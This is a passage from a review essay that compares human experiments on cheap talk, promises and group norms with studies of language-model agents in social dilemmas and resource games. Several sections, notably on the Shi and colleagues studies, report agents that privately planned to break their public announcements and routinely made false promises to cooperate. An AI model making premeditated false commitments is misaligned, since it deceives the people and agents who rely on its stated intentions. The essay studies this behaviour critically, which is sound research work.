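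In single-round games, English messages lowered cooperation by 17 percentage points in mixed pairs playing the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, they raised it from 0% to 14% in pairs of selfish agents. Messages made of decimal numbers lowered cooperation in mixed pairs by 17 points in the stag hunt and by 15 in the prisoner's dilemma. The differences in size between these effects are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. More importantly, talk lowered cooperation in the stag hunt, where theory usually predicts that it will help players reach the better outcome.

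Results from the other models don't support the claim either. In single-round games, English messages reduced cooperation among DeepSeek-V3 agents in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. After talking in English, pairs of selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated only 2% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 4% in the stag hunt. Pairs of cooperative agents cooperated at least 98% of the time with English messages in every single-round game, but most of them cooperated nearly as often without messages.

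Buscemi and colleagues also gave the two games different stories. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects try to minimise a penalty, while in the stag hunt, two hunters try to maximise a reward. A difference in results between the games could therefore come from the stories as well as the payoffs.

### Dividing a shared stock

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) comes closer to a direct test because it varies how far the agents' goals conflict within one game. Two agents share a stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that need particular combinations of resources and earn points when completed. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then buy resources without seeing each other's orders. If they order more of any resource than the stock contains, both earn nothing that round. A game lasts four rounds.

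Yao and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the highest total the two agents could earn together by the sum of what each could earn with the stock to itself. A ratio of 1.0 means each agent can get its best result without hurting the other, while 0.5 means they must together give up half of that sum. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain the agents' failures when they work together.

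The results measure efficiency, the points a pair earned as a share of the most it could have earned. The averages below cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The last column divides the gain from talk by the difference between efficiency without talk and 100%.

| Ratio | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Gain in points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
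| 0.5 (competing goals) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 45.2 | 55% |
| 0.8 (mixed goals) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 46.3 | 65% |
| 1.0 (compatible goals) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 30.4 | 70% |

Where talk helped most depends on the measure. In percentage points, it helped least when goals were compatible, but those agents already did fairly well in silence and so had less to gain. As a share of the possible remaining gain, talk helped them most. Talk also raised the rate at which pairs found the best joint plan by more percentage points when goals were compatible (from 39.7% to 70.2%) than when they competed (from 7.5% to 33.0%).

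The silent comparison also rests on little data. Yao and colleagues ran only four silent games for each combination of model, level of conflict and type of partnership, and only between agents running on the same model. Gains of 30 to 46 points are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the ranking of the three levels of conflict is less certain.

Even the competing agents had a strong shared interest in keeping their combined orders within the stock. Without talk, they exceeded it in nearly four out of five rounds. If one agent says it will take six units of stone and the other believes it, the other does best to order no more than what is left. If the two have agreed to use up the stock, neither can gain by ordering more, because the extra unit would leave both with nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent does better by breaking a promise to cooperate. The large gain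 under competition shows that agents can use talk to divide a scarce resource, but it is weak evidence of whether talk would stop them from exploiting a partner who trusts them.

### What goes wrong after the talking

The agents with competing goals lost more than a third of the available points, although they could tell each other everything they needed to know. Yao and colleagues attribute this to failures of grounding, which is how people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough to act.

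Some agents settled for a plan too early. In 339 rounds, the pair stayed within the stock but missed the best result, then had a chance to improve when the same scenario came up again. They repeated the same allocation in 29.2% of these cases. Agents also fell back on equal splits, which were often wasteful because the two sides needed different things. Resetting one agent's memory between rounds made GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash less likely to find the best plan, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5.

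The failure that matters most for coordination is that agents sometimes abandoned agreements they had just made. In some rounds an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the proposer then worked out a new order from scratch as if the conversation had not happened. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the transcripts, and it found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which the pair ordered too much. The model's labels matched human judgements only moderately well, so this figure is rough.

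To test whether missing information was to blame, the researchers gave Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini full descriptions of each other's projects before they talked. Rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%. Efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the pairs found the best joint plan no more often. They still abandoned agreements in 13.8% of rounds, barely down from 14.8%.

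In cheap-talk theory, Aumann and Farrell disagree about whether a speaker has a reason to keep her word, but both assume that a player who has a reason to do something will do it. An AI agent, however, may lose track of its plan between the conversation and the choice, and its partner can't guard against that by studying the payoffs. Yao and colleagues didn't test human pairs, so we don't know whether people would do better at this task.

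### Does talk help most where interests align?

People match the theory in only one respect. Clark and colleagues found that, among coordination games, messages work less well when each player has a reason to mislead the other. But across social dilemmas, Jin and colleagues found that communication raises cooperation more when interests conflict more. And in the single-round prisoner's dilemma in Amsterdam, where information alone should not raise cooperation, free conversation raised it from 21% to 77%.

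The evidence for AI agents is too mixed to support a conclusion. Madmoun and Lahlou found a very large effect where interests were fully aligned, but they did not test a comparable game in which interests conflicted. Buscemi and colleagues compared games and found that the model and its assigned personality mattered more than the payoffs. Yao and colleagues varied the conflict of interest, but their result depends on the measure used.

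Aumann expected rabbit hunters to claim that they would hunt stag. The selfish GPT-4o agent in the printed exchange instead announced that it would defect, giving up any advantage that a lie might have brought. If agents are generally this candid, their messages are more informative than a selfish human player's would be, and talk between them will raise or lower cooperation depending on what they intend to do.

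Some selfish GPT-4o agents cooperated in the single-round prisoner's dilemma after talking, while none did without talking. Candour can't explain this, because defecting would have left such an agent with a smaller penalty however sure it was of its partner.

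## Promises: why people keep them, and whether agents do

Many people keep a promise even when they would earn more by breaking it. In the Amsterdam experiment, most of those who promised to cooperate did cooperate, although each would have earned 4 euros more by defecting, whatever their partner chose.

Economists have two main explanations for why people keep promises. One is guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. The other is a preference for keeping one's word, whatever anyone expects. The two are hard to tell apart because a promise normally both commits the speaker and raises the listener's expectations.

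### Guilt aversion and the preference for keeping one's word

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises with a two-player game. Player A chooses to stay out or go in. If he goes in, player B decides whether to roll a die, which costs her money but gives him a good chance of a prize.

| What happens | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | $5 | $5 |
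| A goes in and B does not roll | $0 | $14 |
| A goes in and B rolls | $12 with probability 5/6, otherwise $0 | $10 |

If A goes in and ends up with nothing, he can't tell whether B refused to roll the die or rolled the losing number, so fear of being caught gives B little reason to keep a promise.

Guilt aversion adds a term to B's payoff:

own money − g × (what she believes A expects − what her choice gives him on average).

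The term counts only when A gets less than he expects, and g measures how much B minds. Suppose B believes that A expects her to roll with probability q. A roll is worth $10 to him on average, so he expects 10q dollars. If she doesn't roll, he gets nothing and her payoff is 14 − 10gq. If she rolls, he gets at least what he expected and her payoff is 10. She therefore rolls if gq is above 0.4, which means g must be above 0.8 when q is 0.5, but only above 0.5 when q is 0.8. A promise that raises q from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the choice of everyone whose g is between 0.5 and 0.8.

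If B prefers to keep her word, breaking a promise reduces her payoff by a fixed amount k. She keeps a promise to roll if k is above $4, regardless of q.

Without messages, 56% of the As went in and 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a message, the figures rose to 74% and 67%. Charness and Dufwenberg also asked the Bs to guess how strongly the As expected them to roll. Bs who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't, as guilt aversion predicts.

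This correlation is weak evidence, because people who mean to roll may assume that others expect it of them. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, avoided the problem by asking one player what he expected and then telling the other player the answer. The correlation between expectations and generosity almost vanished.

### Vanberg's partner switch

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the promise from the expectation. He used the same payoffs for rolling and not rolling, but took away A's choice to stay out. The experiment went as follows:

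1. Two people exchanged messages before either knew who would make the decision. Many promised to roll if the choice fell to them.
2. The computer made one of them the decision-maker and the other the recipient.
3. In about half the cases, the computer then gave the decision-maker a different recipient, who had talked with somebody else.
4. The decision-maker learned of the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation. The recipient learned nothing about it.
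5. The decision-maker chose whether to roll.

Recipients who had heard a promise expected the same whether or not a switch took place, but after a switch, the decision-maker had made no promise to the new recipient. If guilt aversion alone explained promise-keeping, decision-makers should have rolled equally often in both cases.

In Vanberg's experiment, about 73% of decision-makers rolled when they had made the promise themselves, against about 54% when someone else had made it. Their beliefs about what the recipient expected were similar in both cases, so expectations can't explain the 19-point difference. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping promises as such.

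Guilt might still play a part if people feel it mainly about expectations they raised themselves. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and Expectations*, varied what promisors could believe about their partners' expectations while leaving the promise in place. People kept their promises more often when they believed their partner expected more. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that expectations matter once someone has made a promise, which would fit both Vanberg's result and their own.

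Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, described situations to people and varied the promise and the other person's expectation separately. Each mattered by itself, and expectations mattered more when a promise had created them. The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake, but it seems plausible that people care about both keeping their word and what the other person expects.

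How people make a promise also matters. In *Bare Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2010) offered players a ready-made promise to send, which worked much less well than letting them write their own message.

Even so, people in earlier experiments broke about a quarter of their promises, according to *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper also analyses games in which 42 people played a repeated dilemma against GPT-4o agents and could talk before each round. Of the choices people announced, 96% were to cooperate, but they defected after 27.6% of those announcements. When someone announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, they carried it out only 40% of the time.

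Researchers can test both explanations' predictions on agents without assuming that the agents feel anything. An agent that behaves as guilt aversion predicts should cooperate more often when its partner expects more, while one that behaves as though it prefers to keep its word should cooperate more often when it made the promise itself.

### Announcements that the experimenters assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six one-shot games for three to five players. They told one model the rules, what it had supposedly announced and what the other players, who were invented, had announced, and then asked for its actual choice. They varied the announcements systematically, asked each question five times and counted the most common answer.

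| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The group splits the bill, so the expensive dish pays whatever the others order |
| Public goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | The group gets back 1.5 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back at most half a token |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | A volunteer gets $0 and anyone else gets $1, but all lose $5 if nobody volunteers |
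| El Farol bar | Go or stay at home | Going pays $10 if fewer than half go and loses $5 otherwise |
| Fishing | Catch 0–5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player |
| Weakest link | Effort of 0–5 | Each player gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own |

On average, the models deviated from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2%.

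These rates measure something different from the human ones, which look far better. People choose what to promise, whereas the researchers gave the models every possible announcement, including foolish ones. A player that completely ignored its announcements would contradict them half the time in the three games with two options and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six options. That averages 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The models' 56.6% average is only about 10 points below what such a player would score.

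Some deviations also helped the group. In one example from the fishing game, the model announces a catch of two fish and two others announce four each. If all three keep their promises, they catch ten fish, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches one fish instead of two, it saves the lake and earns more itself, but the researchers still count this as a lie.

To separate such cases, Shi and colleagues asked how each deviation would change the outcome if all the other players kept to their announcements. When a deviation could benefit the model without harming the group, models took it 72.9% of the time on average. When it could benefit the model only at the group's expense, they took it 38.4% of the time. Models made deviations that helped the group but not themselves in 27.7% of the scenarios that allowed them, and deviations that helped neither in 19.3%.

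The public goods game is more revealing, because keeping a promise to contribute always costs the model money. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B deviated from their assigned promises in 83% of scenarios, the same rate as a player that always contributes nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated in only 42% to 49%, depending on group size, and always by giving less than announced. It kept 41% to 50% of its assigned promises to contribute something, while Qwen3-30B kept all of its own.

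The assigned announcement must have influenced these two models, since a player that ignored it would deviate in 83% of scenarios. This influence is the closest thing in the study to human promise-keeping. But the models may have just repeated a number they had been shown, as GPT-4o agents in Buscemi and colleagues' experiment copied figures from the payoff table.

### Did the models notice that they were breaking a promise?

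Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without any stated awareness of doing so. They had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 deviations on a five-point scale, where the lowest score meant that the explanation did not mention the announcement.

Their counts only partly support this conclusion. About half of the explanations (10,132) received the lowest score, and they were the majority for only three of the nine models. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini but 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3-235B.

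The models' explanations are also a poor guide to how they chose. The prompt asked for the action and then brief reasoning, so some models may have written their reasons after choosing. In one printed example, Qwen3-30B was assigned an announcement of zero fish and caught five, but wrote that catching any would violate its promise and concluded that zero was the best choice.

### Can one break a promise that one never made?

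The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same choices. They argue that if models break even assigned commitments, they would likely break their own.

This would not follow for people. Vanberg's decision-makers cooperated less often when someone else had made the promise, and the ready-made promises in Charness and Dufwenberg's later experiment did little to raise cooperation. A person who had no say in an announcement hasn't promised anything, so she could ignore it and still keep her own promises.

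The argument may be stronger for language models. A model that answers each prompt separately has no record of its earlier announcement except what the prompt includes, so it may be unable to distinguish its own announcement from a plausible one that the researchers invented. But letting models write their own announcements is a more direct test, and the same group ran one in a companion study.

### Agents that make their own announcements

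Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of the same six games. They used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and ran each combination of game and group 20 times. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating its intended action. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing those before it. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements, along with its own plan, and chose its action. After the round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

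The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where all agents ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the premeditation rate, the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
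| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The rates range from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama. The conclusion of *When Agents Lie* reports this as the range for a single model, but the widest range for any one model is Llama's, from 10% to 98.6%.

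Claude's perfect record in the weakest-link game is weak evidence about whether it keeps promises. If everyone announces an effort of 5 and an agent believes the others, it earns 5 points by choosing 5 and less by choosing anything else. Its announcement is self-committing, so even a completely selfish agent would keep it.

The diner's dilemma and the public goods game are better tests, because an agent there earns more in the current round by breaking a promise to cooperate. The first round is the most informative, since the agents had no history to react to. In that round, Claude agents broke 100% of their announcements in both games, while GPT agents broke 90% in the diner's dilemma and 97% in the public goods game. The payoffs show that the agents announced cooperation and then gave little or nothing. In these two games, the results support the earlier inference that GPT and Claude agents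 readily broke promises they had written themselves.

Most of these agents had stated the deviation in their private plans. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where its agents had planned the deviation for only 4.5% of the announcements they broke. Planning to break a promise differs from changing one's mind under temptation, and a person who felt bound by her word would presumably not make a promise she already meant to break. But the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

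### Fewer broken promises, but not always more cooperation

After the first round of the diner's dilemma, Claude agents mostly stopped promising to cooperate, so their rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 6% in the second round and stayed below 30%. But they still earned 2 points each per round, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish, instead of the 3 they would have earned if all had ordered the cheap one.

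GPT agents in the public goods game followed the same pattern. By the last round, they broke only 5% of their announcements but contributed almost nothing.

Claude agents did better in that game. Their broken announcements fell from 100% in the first round to 8% in the last, while average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07 tokens. Each agent earns half a token more when every agent contributes one more token, so the average contribution must have risen from zero to about 2.1 of a possible 5 tokens. But a selfish agent might also keep its announcements and contribute more, to encourage the others to contribute in later rounds. There were also no groups without announcements, so we don't know whether the announcements helped.

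A broken announcement need not be a betrayal, and Llama agents are the clearest example. In the diner's dilemma, they nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements, yet earned 2.99 points each, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation. GPT agents broke announcements about equally often but earned only 2.00.

Neither explanation of why people keep promises accounts for what the Llama agents did. They hadn't promised to order the cheap dish, and their announcements gave the others no reason to expect it. They also rated one another's trustworthiness at 1.07 out of 5, close to the lowest possible score, while all of them were cooperating.

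### Mixed groups

The researchers also put different models in the same group. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 points per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the others 2.62. The Llama agent did worse in both kinds of group when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

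According to Shi and colleagues, this is because Llama treats announcements as binding and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk and order the expensive dish anyway.

The explanation that Llama took announcements as binding fits the groups with Claude poorly. When the other four agents order the expensive dish, the Llama agent earns 2 points by doing the same and loses 1.80 by ordering the cheap one. Its average earnings therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, mostly by saying they would order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, while the Claude agents broke only 14% and mostly said truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. If Llama had taken announcements as binding, it should have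 ordered the cheap dish more often with GPT than with Claude.

The Llama agent may instead have tended to order the cheap dish whatever it heard, as it did among other Llama agents. *When Agents Lie* doesn't test this. It measures how often each agent's action matched another's announcement, but a match can be a coincidence. The Claude agents' actions matched the Llama agent's announcements more often (80%) than its actions matched theirs (55%).

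The payoff gap also reversed when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents. The Llama agents earned 4.38 points on average and the GPT agents 1.53. An agent that always orders the expensive dish earns at least 2 points, so the GPT agents must sometimes have ordered the cheap one. The paper doesn't discuss this result. In the other games the gaps varied in size and direction, and those in the weakest-link game were small.

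Groups that combined GPT and Claude had no such gap. All the agents ordered the expensive dish, so each earned about 2 points. The results support the conclusion that a model that cooperates with copies of itself can lose heavily when grouped with other models, but they do not yet show that a different understanding of promises is the reason.

### Apologies

An apology often carries an implied promise to behave better. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether agents keep it in the prisoner's dilemma. They told two agents running on the same model what each had supposedly done in the last round. Each agent could apologise at no cost, in up to 30 words. The agents then saw each other's messages and chose whether to cooperate.

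GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents almost always apologised when told that they had defected, and rarely otherwise. After apologising for defecting on a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%. Their partners, which had supposedly suffered the defection, cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time, respectively. An apology from these models reliably signalled that they would cooperate, but their partners often did not cooperate in return.

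Claude Opus 4.8 defected without apologising often enough to allow a comparison. After defecting on a cooperative partner, it cooperated 73% of the time when it apologised and 41% when it did not. After mutual defection, the figures were 79% and 51%. The apology may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose whether to apologise, and whatever led an agent to apologise may also have led it to cooperate.

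Apologies from Mistral Large 3 were a poor sign that it would cooperate. When told that it had cooperated and its partner had defected, it apologised every time. In the condition without earlier history, all 30 of these cases ended in mutual defection, although both sides had apologised. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it did not.

In a second experiment, agents could back an apology by taking on some of the partner's penalty, so the apology was no longer cheap talk. When only one agent had defected, such apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not.

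### Which human explanation fits?

These experiments give little support to either explanation. Guilt aversion depends on what an agent believes its partner expects, and none of the three studies with agents varied or measured that belief independently of the announcement. The trust ratings in *When Agents Lie* come closest, but they measure whether an agent thinks others are reliable, not what it thinks others expect of it. Testing the other explanation requires comparing an agent's own promise with someone else's, which the studies don't do.

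When GPT-5.5 cooperates after apologizing, it could be acting as guilt aversion predicts, because the apology has raised its partner's expectations. It could equally be acting as if it preferred to keep its word. Or it may simply be producing the text most consistent with its prompt, which includes the apology.

The false promises in the diner's dilemma and the public goods game are stronger evidence, but only against a large effect. In the five-player diner's dilemma, an agent earns 3.80 points more by ordering the expensive dish than the cheap one. GPT and Claude agents usually ordered the expensive dish in the first round. If their promises discouraged them from doing so at all, the effect was usually too weak to outweigh the extra points.

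The agents may have broken their promises so often only because they were following instructions. In both studies by Shi and colleagues, the prompts told each agent that its goal was to maximise its final payout. An agent that follows this literally should give no weight to keeping its word or to its partner's disappointment. People in the laboratory also earn money from their choices, but experimenters usually let them decide how much else matters. To learn whether the models give promises any weight of their own, researchers would have to run the same games without that instruction.

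Nobody appears to have run Vanberg's partner switch on language models. The assigned announcements in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* are the closest substitute, but the prompt always presented the announcement as the model's own. In a switch, the agent would learn that its new partner had received a promise from another agent. A guilt-averse agent would honour that promise as often as one it had made itself, but so would an agent that merely repeats whatever action its prompt mentions. Researchers would therefore need to add a control to the human design before they could infer why an agent keeps a promise.

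## Group discussion and the making of norms

A promise commits one person to another. A group that talks can also settle on a rule, such as "everyone contributes everything", that applies to every member of the group, including those who said nothing. The rule is a norm if members follow it because they expect the others to follow it and think the others expect them to follow it too.

Unlike a promise between two people, a norm may stop binding a whole group when one member openly refuses to follow it, because each member's reason for following it depends on the others. But people who had no part in making a norm can also come to follow it, such as a newcomer who learns how things are done.

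### What discussion does in human groups

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*, had groups of eight people each choose once, anonymously, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators received $2.50 and defectors $12, but each defection also cost the group $12, or $1.50 per person. A lone defector therefore kept $10.50, but if all eight defected, they each got nothing.

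Some groups did not talk, some spent ten minutes estimating the incomes of people in their town, and some discussed the dilemma itself. In a fourth condition, members discussed the dilemma and then each said what they would do, without being bound by it. Cooperation was 27% without talk and 35% after the talk about incomes, which is the small effect that He and colleagues cite. It was 74% when groups discussed the dilemma and 84% when members also declared what they would do, so most of the gain came from discussing the dilemma.

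This leaves it unclear what the relevant discussion changed. Beliefs about the others may have affected people's choices, since defectors expected about four times as much defection as cooperators did. But, as in the Amsterdam experiment, the choices may have shaped the stated beliefs.

Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988), in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, tested whether discussion makes people care about their group. They divided 14 people at random into two subgroups of seven. Each person could keep $6 or give it up, in which case the experimenters doubled it and shared it among six other people. Those six were either the rest of the giver's own subgroup or members of the other one. Discussion within a subgroup raised giving to about 70% when the money stayed in that subgroup. When the money went to the other subgroup, giving remained at about 30%, roughly the level without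 discussion. If discussion had made people more generous in general, giving to the other subgroup should have risen too.

In a second experiment, promises to cooperate predicted cooperation only in groups where every member had made one. In the other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than people who had not, and cooperation did not rise steadily with the number of promises. This pattern is hard to explain if each promise works separately, as in the two-person experiments. It looks more like a group agreement that takes effect once everyone has joined. However, the experimenters did not assign the promises, so the groups where everyone promised may have been more cooperative from the start.

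Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested whether group identity or commitment explains the effect of discussion by varying how much one person's contribution could help the group. When a contribution is useless, concern for the group gives no reason to make it, but a promise still does. Discussion raised cooperation even in that case, which favours commitment. The two results are compatible if people feel bound by an agreement with their own group and much less by obligations to outsiders.

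### Agreements without enforcement

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied whether such agreements last. Eight people each had 25 tokens per round to put into a safe investment or a common pool. A safe token earned 5 points. A token in the pool earned 23 − 0.25X points, where X was the total number of tokens in the pool, so each added token reduced the return on the others.

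A group that puts X tokens in the pool gains 18X − 0.25X² points over the safe investment. The gain peaks at 324 points, when X = 36. If each player maximizes their own gain, taking the others' choices as given, their investment x satisfies 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0. Eight identical players would then invest 8 tokens each, 64 in total, and the group would gain 128 points, about 40% of the maximum.

Groups that could not talk obtained 21% of the maximum. A single discussion raised the figure to 55%, and repeated discussion to 73%. After one discussion, 25% of decisions broke the group's agreement, compared with 13% when members could keep talking. Players saw only the group total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who.

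Players in other groups could pay to fine one another but could not talk. They earned 37% of the maximum, or 9% after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Talk alone therefore did better than fines alone. Groups that talked and chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, but their agreements were no longer cheap talk.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the first large test of this kind with language-model agents. The models it tested are now old. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Two other versions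 replace the fish with pasture and clean river water.

Even with talk, most of the 15 models failed to sustain the resource, many in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Piatti and colleagues then removed discussion for the four models that had sustained the resource in more than 10% of runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Overuse, the share of catches above the sustainable limit, was 22% higher without talk, though it is unclear from the wording whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

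The figure does not describe the 15 models as a whole. Agents make their first catch before they talk, so talk could not have saved a group that emptied the lake in the first month. Choosing models because they did well with talk also tends to exaggerate talk's effect.

In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. A language model classified 54% of their statements as negotiation, 45% as information, and only 1% in a category that covered excuses and punishment. The agents therefore made rules far more often than they criticized anyone for breaking them.

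One test came close to showing whether these rules bind agents who did not make them. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, a fifth joined with instructions to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish survived. Across the three versions, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, but the results varied widely, with every fishing group surviving the newcomer and no pasture group doing so. In one printed fishing run, the newcomer took a large first catch and then cut back after talking with the others.

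*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishing version three times for each of several models, and the same models passed and failed as before. It did not repeat the comparison without talk, so the 22% figure still comes only from the original experiment.

The paper also tested groups that mixed two models. GPT-4o-mini agents fishing with copies of themselves emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took 20 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each. In a conversation printed in the paper, a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed to keep to it if everyone else did. All three groups with this mix lasted the full 12 months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, only one group in three did.

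### The Hierarchical Game

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared public with private messages. Its Hierarchical Game is a public goods game in which a manager and elections are optional. The communication experiment used neither, so its messages were cheap talk.

Five agents running on the same model each received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds. The experimenters multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the agents, so each contributed token returned 0.32 to every agent and the contributor lost 0.68 on each token. A public message went to the whole group and a private one to a single recipient. The table gives the cooperation rate, with the average contribution in brackets.

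| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
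| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.3) | 62% (5.7) |
| Average | 59% (5.9) | 70% (9.5) | 92% (14.5) | 92% (14.7) |

Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, so an agent that gave one token scored the same as one that gave all 20. This measure misses part of the effect of communication. Claude's cooperation rate was 100% throughout, but its contributions doubled with public messages. Public messages raised average contributions from 30% to 72% of the agents' tokens, but GPT-4o gave half its tokens both without communication and when it could use both channels.

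Seyedin and colleagues argue that private messages can be worse for cooperation than silence, because they invite side deals, whereas public messages create norms. The evidence is that Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time in silence and 31.5% with private messages. But the study ran the silent condition twice, and in the other run Gemini cooperated 96% of the time. The two silent runs were supposedly identical, yet they differed by 40 points, more than the 24-point fall. No other model cooperated less with private messages than in silence.

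The study's main text gives five trials per setup, but an appendix gives two to five. The communication experiment probably had only two, which would produce 200 decisions, because 111 of 200 is exactly the reported 55.5%. With five trials there would be 500 decisions, and no whole number of them would give that percentage. The study reports no margins of error.

The advantage of public over private messages is better supported, since all six models contributed more with public ones. But this doesn't show that a norm was responsible. A public message reached four agents and a private one reached only one, so agents in the public condition also had more to read, which could explain the difference. Having each agent send the same message privately to all four others would test this, because agents would have as much to read as in the public condition but wouldn't know that the others had received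 the same messages.

Qwen was the model that promised contributions and then withheld them. With public messages only, 33.5% of its messages containing a promise failed the study's honesty test, which flagged a gap of more than 5 tokens, or more than 25% of the promised amount, between the promised and actual contribution. With both channels, 20.3% failed. The study concludes that talk helps willing models coordinate but does not make unwilling ones cooperate. However, talk changed the behavior of the least willing models a great deal. Qwen went from contributing nothing in silence to contributing in more than half of its decisions, and Grok went from giving almost nothing to giving nearly everything.

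### Conflict games with coded messages

What agents say to one another might help explain why talk works. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, sorted the public messages in a repeated conflict game by content. The condition with talk had only two agents, but they wrote to a shared record and sometimes used it to propose rules.

In every period, each agent chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents did not know that the game would stop after ten periods. Each model played 20 games with talk and 20 without.

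| Model | Games with an attack, no talk | Games with an attack, talk | Characteristic public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | Arguments for attacking (49%), procedural rules (29%) |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | Appeals to collective gains (36%), trust (26%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | Reciprocal pledges (11%), most others too generic to classify |
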